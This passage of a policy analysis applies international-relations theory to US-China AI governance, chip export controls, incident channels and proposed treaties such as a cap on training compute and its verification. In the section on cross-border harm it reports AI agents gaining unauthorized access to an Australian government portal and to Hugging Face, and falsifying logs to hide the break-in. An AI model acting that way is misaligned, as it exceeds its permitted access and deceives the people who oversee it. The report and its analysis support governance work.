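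The WHO is the hardest case for Keohane's claim. Infectious disease links countries closely, and the organization gives its members early warning of outbreaks. Its constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave after a year's notice and payment of its dues. The Trump administration gave the notice but left about $260 million in dues unpaid. It has pursued bilateral health agreements instead, and by the end of 2025 it had signed them with more than a dozen African governments. Keohane thought such separate deals would become too laborious in a dense field. They may work for delivering medicines, but a new virus can appear in a country that has no agreement with the United States.

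Few states have followed the United States out. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave the WHO, two weeks after Trump's decision, and Israel cut ties with several of the listed UN bodies within days of the 2026 order. No other country has left the Paris Agreement. Nicaragua is also leaving UNESCO, but it gave notice in a dispute over a press freedom prize, before the United States did.

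States may leave an institution one after another over several years. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states, including France, left over the next five years. They may have been reacting to Britain's departure or to the same failings that prompted it. Some departures have not led other states to leave, and the difficulty of Britain's exit from the European Union seems to have discouraged other members from leaving.

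The remaining members of the WHO replaced part of the funding the United States had provided. In May 2025 they raised their regular dues by 20 percent, and China promised $500 million over five years. The WHO still faced deep cuts and planned to reduce its staff by nearly a quarter.

At the same meeting, members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on preventing and responding to outbreaks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that it might have been impossible had the United States stayed in the talks, but this is doubtful because American diplomats had helped to negotiate the text for almost three years before Trump withdrew them. The agreement could not open for signature until members agreed on an annex about sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them. That issue divided rich countries from poor ones whether or not the United States took part.

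## How far the conditions hold for frontier AI

The major powers depend on one another in frontier AI in two ways. They exchange chips, materials, models and people, and each can be harmed by systems that another country's companies build. Keohane's idea of interdependence covers both, but by December 2026 the two gave the United States and China conflicting incentives. A country can try to make its own chips instead of importing them, but it has no similar way to protect itself from a foreign system that reaches it over the internet.

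### Chips, materials, models and people

Developers train and run frontier models on specialized chips in large data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In September 2025 it extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China soon suspended the new controls, and the United States delayed its subsidiary rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The two countries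 have since extended this truce to 10 January 2027.

Farrell and Newman described states that exploit their control of a hub. Here each side controls one, and a truce was possible because each had something to withhold. But the truce also gave both governments time to reduce the dependence it rests on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Financial Times in 2025 that China's leverage over rare earths would last 12 to 24 months at most, because the United States was finding other suppliers (interview reported in Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ*). In November 2026 he said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it may buy under licence, while it tried to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

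On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give a China-based company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Frontier developers use tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule is aimed at large projects rather than small rentals.

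The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although US-based companies are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Trump has acknowledged the drawback of such controls, saying that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

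Models also move between China and the United States. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their best models, so American firms can download and run them. American companies keep most of their weights secret but sell access to the models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and train their own models on those answers. This technique, called distillation, gives American companies a reason to restrict access and does little to help either government trust the other's promises about intellectual property.

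Researchers also move between China and the United States. The research group MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Each government can restrict this movement through its own visa and travel rules, so the movement creates little demand for a common institution.

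### Harm that crosses borders

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, reached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

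Australia was exposed to this risk whether or not it had an AI agreement with the United States. Such incidents are therefore better evidence of interdependence than the subjects governments put on a summit agenda. Two cases are too few to show how often such harm will occur. Neither victim was Chinese, but an agent that can reach an Australian portal can presumably reach a Chinese one.

The United States and China are each exposed to harm from the other's AI. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Yet his proposed defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Exposure to harm can make a government want better technology than its rival's, and not necessarily rules.

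The two governments' interests align for some sources of harm but not others. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, told VOA that incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks. Neither country benefits if an experiment shuts down a hospital by mistake, and both would like to keep terrorists from using advanced models. But a government planning its own cyberattack will not warn the target.

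Concern about relative gains should be a smaller obstacle to cooperation on accidents than on chips. If a warning spares each country 3 units of damage, both gain equally, so Grieco's formula values the warning at 3 for each country, however sensitive it is to gaps in gains. In practice, the exchange might be uneven. If American companies operate more of the most capable agents, the United States would probably give more warnings than it received, and China could learn something from each one about what those agents can do.

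### Five linked issues

The table covers five AI issues between the United States and China. The last column gives the direction in which each mainly draws them.

| Issue | How it affects the others | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Fewer chips make copying more attractive to Chinese companies and limit what China's military can run | Self-sufficiency |
| Alleged copying of models | Copies reduce the effect of chip controls and may lack the original's safeguards, so they need tests of their own | Self-sufficiency |
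| Testing before release | Common tests would help to define a serious incident, but results can show a rival what a model could do in war | Rules, where the tests reveal little |
| Incident warnings | A prompt warning could keep the victim from mistaking an accident for a military attack | Rules |
| Military use | Each side wants to deny the other chips, but both could lose from a war that a machine starts | Self-sufficiency in weapons; rules on human control |

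Of the ten possible pairs among the five issues, at least six are linked in the ways listed here. That is a high share, although the number of issues is still small. In Keohane's terms, these links should make separate agreements awkward, because a deal on testing, for instance, depends on what each side fears about military use. They also create chances for side-payments.

The two governments now have a forum for such trades. They held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026 as part of their regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials discuss tariffs and investment there. The US Treasury is also involved in both the talks and the chip controls. Bessent leads the talks, and Katten reports that his department helped write the November rule. He can therefore weigh a concession on one against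 a gain on the other, which Keohane thought was hard when different ministries were responsible.

These links can also spread disputes from one issue to another. Guo Shan, a partner at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She added that Chinese officials saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. Bessent has tried to keep at least one issue separate from the rivalry, saying that human control of major military operations has nothing to do with competition.

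### The institutions already in place

Governments have started many talks about AI, but the commitments are mostly voluntary. In the table, REAIM refers to a series of conferences on responsible AI in the military domain.

| Body or process | Form of commitment | Participation of the major powers |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits since 2023 | Voluntary declarations | The United States, China, Britain, France, India and the EU signed in 2023; the United States and Britain refused in Paris in 2025; the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 |
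| Network of AI safety institutes | Voluntary technical cooperation | The United States, Britain, France and the EU were founding members in 2024; China, Russia and India were not |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Reports and discussion | Open to all UN members; the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding treaty, which needs five ratifications to take effect | The United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024 |
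| G7 and OECD processes | Voluntary principles, and a code of conduct for companies | The United States, Britain, France and the EU; the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, endorsed principles based on the OECD's in 2019 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Formal organization that China proposed in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai | China is the sponsor |
| REAIM | Voluntary declarations | The United States and China endorsed the first in 2023; Britain and France endorsed that of February 2026, but the United States and China did not |
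| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Voluntary guidelines | The United States, Britain and France, but not China, Russia or India |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Discussion by consensus under a 1980 weapons convention | All six states take part, and any of them can block a result |

The Council of Europe convention, the only treaty on the list, does little to limit frontier AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

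Voluntary declarations are also poor evidence of what governments value. In February 2026 the United States and China endorsed the broad New Delhi declaration on AI but declined to endorse REAIM's text on military AI. In the same month the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China supports the UN's work but is also seeking supporters of its own. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026).

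The military talks have not produced common rules either. The UN discussions on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, have run in their present form since 2017. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly committee's resolution on these weapons. A year later China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement in favour of multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. China gave up little, since the statement set no limits, and it had reasons to court the Netherlands, the home of the chipmaking equipment company ASML. The Dutch foreign minister opposed an American bill that would tighten controls on such equipment.

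AI therefore already has a regime complex, but it has little of what makes older institutions useful for building new ones. Keohane expected governments to learn through an institution whether their partners keep their promises. A declaration in favour of trustworthy AI contains almost no commitments specific enough for anyone to tell whether a government has broken them. The network of safety institutes does more, because its members have run joint tests of models, but China has not been part of it.

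The United States and China instead used the trade consultations they already had. This supports the second half of Keohane's claim, since a working channel in another field was more useful to them than nine processes devoted to AI. Relying on the trade channel also makes the AI talks vulnerable if the trade truce fails.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The present talks are a second attempt. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, as Fudan University recounts. When the two presidents met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting.

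At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said it would include a protocol to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said China was interested in talking because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, observed that Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

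The September summit in Washington produced the clearest result. The White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, according to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both and said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The fact sheet uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". The ministry said it respected the American wording but used "artificial intelligence" in its own statement, as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

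The governments did not announce what counts as an incident or what each must report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Without a reporting threshold, a government that stays silent breaks no rule. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need technical staff. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country.

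In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is easier than sharing results, because a state can share a method without revealing what a particular model can do.

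After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that, in the same interview, he described it as an agreement that no *major* military operation should start without a human. These commitments differ, since an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles might break the first but not the second.

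No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi spoke more broadly, saying the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. He may have meant to include weapons, but he did not mention them in that passage.

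Trump, Xi and Putin could put a shared principle in writing when they wanted to. Their joint declaration at Shenzhen affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. That repeated a formula Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985, whereas a text on military AI would have needed new definitions, so the lack of one does not show that Bessent invented the agreement. But other governments cannot hold either side to words that only one of them has reported, and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons remains the firmer commitment, although it covers much less.

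Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details or date. Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the US and Chinese governments had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November.

### What each government objects to

Trump's main objection to limits on AI development is that the United States is ahead. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Afterwards he told reporters the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the US lead at between one and two years and said a leader does not open its technology to others. In Shenzhen he rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI.

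Trump's officials also object to giving an international body authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift "toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This objection would apply even if the United States were behind in AI. But it rules out less than Trump's language suggests, because two governments can agree on limits without creating an organization to enforce them. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety, according to CNA.

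China's published objections are mainly to limits that other countries impose on it. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. Its commerce ministry said in November 2026 that it was strongly dissatisfied with the new American chip rule and would take countermeasures if the United States went ahead. Trump claimed in September that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, but four days later the Chinese foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

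China supports the UN but might still reject limits on its own laboratories. Chatham House, the London research institute, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. The second argument leaves out foreign laboratories, such as those in Shanghai, which American law cannot restrain.

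Grieco's argument fits frontier AI better than it fits most trade disputes. Two countries lead the field, each regards the other as a possible enemy, and both expect AI to add to military power. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. Each side can therefore suspect that the other wants a limit to preserve or close the gap.

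### Converging or stalled

Some analysts think the major powers are nonetheless starting to agree on the worst dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists four that recur in national policies: cyberattacks, help in making biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also finds that several countries approach these dangers in similar ways. South Korean law and a Chinese standards framework single out models trained with around 10²⁶ operations. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their models before release. California, New York and China have rules or frameworks for reporting serious incidents.

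The piece first appeared as an opinion article in Forbes and promotes a think tank's proposal for a global compact, which is a reason to stress agreement. Its examples are real, but most fit Keohane's definition of harmony better than his definition of cooperation. If China and the United States each test models because they fear what their own companies might release, neither has changed a policy to accommodate the other. Similar rules would still make an agreement easier to negotiate, because two countries that already use nearly the same threshold have one less issue to settle.

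Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues instead that the United States wants little from other countries on AI regulation, that smaller powers have no leverage, and that governments disagree about how important AI will be. He adds that even a good agreement might not survive, because each new advance would change what governments wanted while they were still negotiating. He expects governments to make narrow deals after a crisis rather than build broad institutions beforehand. Chatham House likewise judged that US-Chinese competition had stalled discussions of global governance.

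Both wrote before the September summit. The incident channel is the kind of narrow bargain Leicht expected. The United States proposed an alert system in September, after the summer's incidents. But Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, before the agents reached the Australian portal or Hugging Face, so those incidents cannot fully explain the effort. "Standstill" is now too strong for relations between the two governments, though it still describes any effort to limit what laboratories may develop.

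Shared fear has so far led the United States and China to agree only on measures that barely constrain them. A warning channel and an exchange of testing methods leave both countries free to build whatever they like. Keohane's first condition holds for accidents and for misuse by third parties, because neither government can fully protect itself alone. The condition is much weaker for AI development, because each government still thinks it can do better by getting ahead, and chip controls give China another reason to reduce its dependence on the United States.

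The channel's value will depend on what happens when an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese system, or the reverse. A government that gives an early warning will have to admit a failure to its main rival. Doing so when it could have kept quiet will be better evidence that it values the arrangement than any statement its leaders have made at a summit.

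## Which frontier AI agreements states would have reason to join

Proposals for AI agreements range from a hotline for warnings between two governments to a treaty that would ban the training of more capable models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to classify them. Duncan Snidal, a coauthor, had written about relative gains in the 1990s.

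Ho and colleagues described four institutions. A commission would report what scientists know about AI's risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A governance organization would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A "collaborative" would give poorer countries access to advanced models, and a research project would pool scientists and computing power to work on safety. Ho and colleagues left open how to persuade states to take part and expected monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult.

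Later proposals tried to give states a reason to join. One offers chips to countries that accept safeguards, and another relies on a shared fear of catastrophe to support a limit on training. The table compares these two with three less demanding agreements. The row on other issues counts each agreement's links to the five issues discussed earlier: chip exports, copying of models, testing, incident warnings and military use.

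| | Incident notification | Scientific panel | Common testing standards | Chips for safeguards | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Any state that another country's AI could harm | Mostly states without leading laboratories | Companies that sell abroad, and governments that buy from them | Chip importers, and exporters that want influence | Every state, if the danger is real |
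| Other issues it touches | 2 (testing, military use) | 1 (testing) | 3 (copying, incidents, military use) | 3 (copying, testing, military use) | 4 (chips, copying, testing, military use) |
| Existing body that could carry it | The US-China AI dialogue | The UN scientific panel | The network of AI safety institutes | None, though chip exporters already coordinate their controls | None |
| What members must verify | That nobody hid a serious incident | Almost nothing | That the tested model is the one in use | Where the chips are and who uses them | What every large group of chips is doing, including hidden ones |
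| Effect on relative power | Small; the state with more AI agents reveals more | Very small | Favours the state whose tests become the standard | Strengthens the exporters | Could freeze the leader's advantage or end it |
| How a state could leave | Stop sending warnings | Stop sending experts and money | Return to its own tests | Give up certification and lose later chips | Four to twelve months' notice in the main proposals |

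### Agreements that cost little to join

Incident notification has an encouraging precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, and by then Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires states to warn other states of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The United States, the Soviet Union and China joined. They did not need a new organization, because the IAEA could pass on the warnings. The convention lets each state decide whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon, which made it easier for the nuclear powers to accept.

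An AI agreement could copy most of this, including the exception for weapons, and states have good reason to join one. But a government would have a better chance of hiding an embarrassing AI accident than the Soviet Union had of hiding its nuclear one. Radiation revealed the Soviet accident, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave no clear sign of where it came from.

A scientific panel most helps governments that have no leading laboratory and must otherwise rely on what foreign companies tell them. The United States has less to learn from one, and it can read the reports without being a member. That may be why it lost so little by voting against the UN panel's membership. The absence of the United States would matter more if American companies then refused to share information with the panel.

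Common tests would save companies from meeting different requirements in every market. States would still disagree about whose tests to use, as they did over the technical standards Krasner studied. They would also need to know that a company had not submitted a safer model than the one it sells. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running both the test and the deployed model in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They doubt that existing chips could keep out a determined state, and they say the science of testing is at an early stage. Allies could accept these weaknesses, but the United States and China have more reason to begin by exchanging testing methods.

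### Chips in return for safeguards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries apply them and promote access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to places under IAEA safeguards.

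This design is attractive because members can withhold something valuable from outsiders, which members of a clean-air treaty cannot do. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them and then abandoned the safeguards would soon fall behind. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies. Reports from just six companies could support a first registry of chip owners.

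Whether a country joins depends on what chips it can get without joining. Suppose the chips it could import as a member are worth 10 units a year to it, the safeguards reduce that benefit by 3, and the chips it could get without joining are worth 4. Joining gives it 7, so it joins. If those other chips improve until they are worth 8, it stays out. The offer therefore becomes less attractive as rival chipmakers catch up.

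For China, which is developing its own chips, this may already have happened. It has little reason to accept foreign inspectors in return for a product it hopes to do without. Belfield expected the agency to consist of American allies without China, citing the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the American-led chip controls, and American and allied fears of Chinese spying. Such an agreement could spread good practice among importers, but it would leave out one of the two leading developers.

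Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, whose chip shipments now need American licences, have stronger reasons to join, because certification could be a more dependable way to get chips than asking Washington each time. As in Gruber's account, though, they might prefer the earlier situation, when they could buy chips without a licence. Belfield concedes that such an agreement would divide countries by whether they are allowed to hold a powerful technology, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

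As an exporter, the United States now decides for itself which countries get its chips, and it can use licences to win concessions on other matters. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, it would have to refuse a friendly country that failed the agency's checks and supply an unfriendly one that passed. Its record with nuclear exports suggests it would seek exceptions, as it did for India in 2008. A looser arrangement, in which certification made a licence easier to get without guaranteeing one, would suit the United States better but give importers less reason to accept inspections.

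### A club of middle powers

Other countries might try to build an agreement without waiting for the United States or China. Even France is a middle power in frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Belfield reports that France's national AI commission recommended a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, along with a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest.

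Such a club would appear to have great leverage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need. Two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. In principle, these suppliers' governments could refuse to serve any developer that rejected their rules.

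They would find it hard to use this power against the United States. Taiwan and South Korea depend on Washington for their defence, and ASML makes the light source, a vital part of its machines, in California. Each supplier would also lose a large share of its income, which gives the others a reason to let it act alone. This would change if Washington had already accepted the rules, but then the club would no longer consist only of middle powers.

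A club based on market access is more realistic. The European Union already imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). If Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil required the same tests, American companies would have a commercial reason to pass them whether or not their government joined. These countries would have much less influence over what companies build and use at home than over what companies sell to them.

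### A cap on training compute

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model, the usual measure of training compute.

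The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to stay in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto its decisions.

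A limit on compute alone would not restrain AI capabilities for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in five years could match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient, and it would have inspectors interview researchers and track where they work. These measures make it far more intrusive than most arms treaties, which limit weapons but don't restrict or monitor scientists.

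The proposed limit on training would have an uncertain effect on relative power. Scher and colleagues say that the United States would give up its technological lead. But it might keep that lead for some time, because existing models could stay in use. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty times the proposed limit. Chinese companies that had not yet trained a model on that scale could not legally do so. Both governments could therefore object, China because the limit protects the American lead and the United States because it keeps that lead from growing.

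### Finding the chips

To verify a cap, inspectors have to know where the chips are and what they are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking newly made chips, monitoring chips in declared data centres, and finding any that a state has hidden. They think states could do the first two even as a breach comes to require less computation. New chips come from only a few factories, and inspectors can have the power to a declared data centre switched off if they cannot tell what its chips are doing.

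Hidden chips are the weak point because satellites, which reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s), may miss smaller ones. The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten use, so a site with 10,000 chips would hold about one in every 2,000. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but the large sites it catalogued hold only 15 percent of the total.

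The height of the cap determines how much a hidden site matters. The table shows how long a site would take to complete a banned run if its chips worked at half their maximum speed.

| Size of hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 56 hours | 7.7 months |

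A site just too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore break the draft treaty's limit in a weekend. If the limit were 10²⁶, breaking it would take the same site most of a year, which would give spies and informers more time to find it. That higher limit would be much easier to police, but it would also permit much more capable models. Several hidden sites could shorten these times by working together on one model.

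Inspectors would therefore need sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers, to whom the draft treaty offers asylum. The treaty also allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but only with the Council's consent, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would raise suspicion but would not show what was at the site.

### How ready the methods are

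Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that countries could begin physical inspections immediately, but that most other verification methods needed years of development. Ansari reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after rating 20 hardware-based methods, of which the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | What it could expose |
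|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site has | Usable now | The site's layout and weak points |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running many chips | Usable now, but cannot by itself tell AI from other heavy computing | Little |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model together | Needs small changes to existing technology | Little, since inspectors need not see the code |
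| Repeating part of the declared work | Whether a developer's records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, if that centre leaks |
| Meters built into chips | How much computation each chip has done | No working prototype | Depends on who controls the meter |

The proposals call for built-in meters that have yet to be developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get enough of them into use, or five and a half to eight years in all. States that signed a cap in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors until at least 2032.

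Software has identified AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but according to Ansari nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes through a data centre's link to the outside world. This would give inspectors evidence about the computing inside without attaching a device to every chip, but it would not help with sites that a state has not declared.

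### What inspections would give away

A laboratory's most valuable secrets are its training methods and its model's weights. The draft treaty would require a developer to report all its code for any run above 10²² operations and let officials examine the training data. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, but an expert can learn a lot by reading code. Many data centres also run work for other customers, including armed forces, and neither government would want a rival to see that work.

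The treaty's enforcement provisions are the greater danger. If a state seems to be building superhuman AI in breach of the agreement, others may respond with "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on data centres. A complete register of chips would then also be a list of targets, and keeping the most powerful chips in a few known buildings would make them easier to attack as well as to monitor. Coe and Vaynman argued that inspection prevents agreement when it makes the inspected state easier to attack, and this treaty would create that problem by design.

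Remote checks would reveal less about a site, but the inspected state has to trust the equipment. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, after American legislators proposed location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden controls. A meter designed in the United States would face the same suspicion unless Chinese engineers could inspect the design and help test it.

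### How fast detection would have to be

Faster progress in AI makes a cap harder to sustain because it increases what a state can gain by cheating. To apply the detection condition from the discussion of compliance, suppose each round lasts a month and a government values each month at 98 percent of the one before. As before, mutual restraint yields 3 a month and punishment yields 1. If cheating yields 5 a month, the agreement survives as long as cheating is detected within 34 months. That limit falls to 9 months if cheating yields 12, and to 3 months if it yields 30.

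The condition assumes that the other side can still punish cheating after detecting it, which may not be true in AI. If a hidden run takes six months and gives the cheat a lasting lead, detecting it in the seventh month is too late, even if the formula allows that delay. Better methods shorten hidden runs, leaving less time to detect them. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that takes a hidden site 12 months today would take 4 months a year from now and about 6 weeks a year after that.

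The draft treaty goes beyond the usual penalty of ending cooperation because a state about to win a race would not mind much if its rivals resumed racing. But harsher and quicker penalties leave less time to check the evidence, and a strike on a data centre that was only training a weather model could start a war.

### Whether a major power would accept a cap

No major power wants an agreement to limit frontier AI development. Trump has refused to slow American development, and China supports UN talks but has not offered to limit its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so neither country has much reason to pause first.

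Their case depends on governments changing their minds about the danger. Suppose, as an invented example, that restraint is worth 3 to a government, winning the race is worth 12, and a disaster is worth −100. If the government puts the chance that the banned system causes a disaster at 5 percent, cheating is worth 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 100 = 6.4, which is more than restraint, so it is tempted to cheat. At 10 percent, cheating is worth only 0.8, and the government would keep the agreement even if nobody could catch it cheating. Cheating and restraint are worth the same at about 8 percent.

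Governments that were convinced of the danger would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would want to hold back and would need only to know that the other did too. Stein thought Keohane had overlooked this situation. Verification would still be useful, but it would not have to be perfect. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. But other experts put it far lower, and a government may believe that a rival's system would be dangerous and its own safe.

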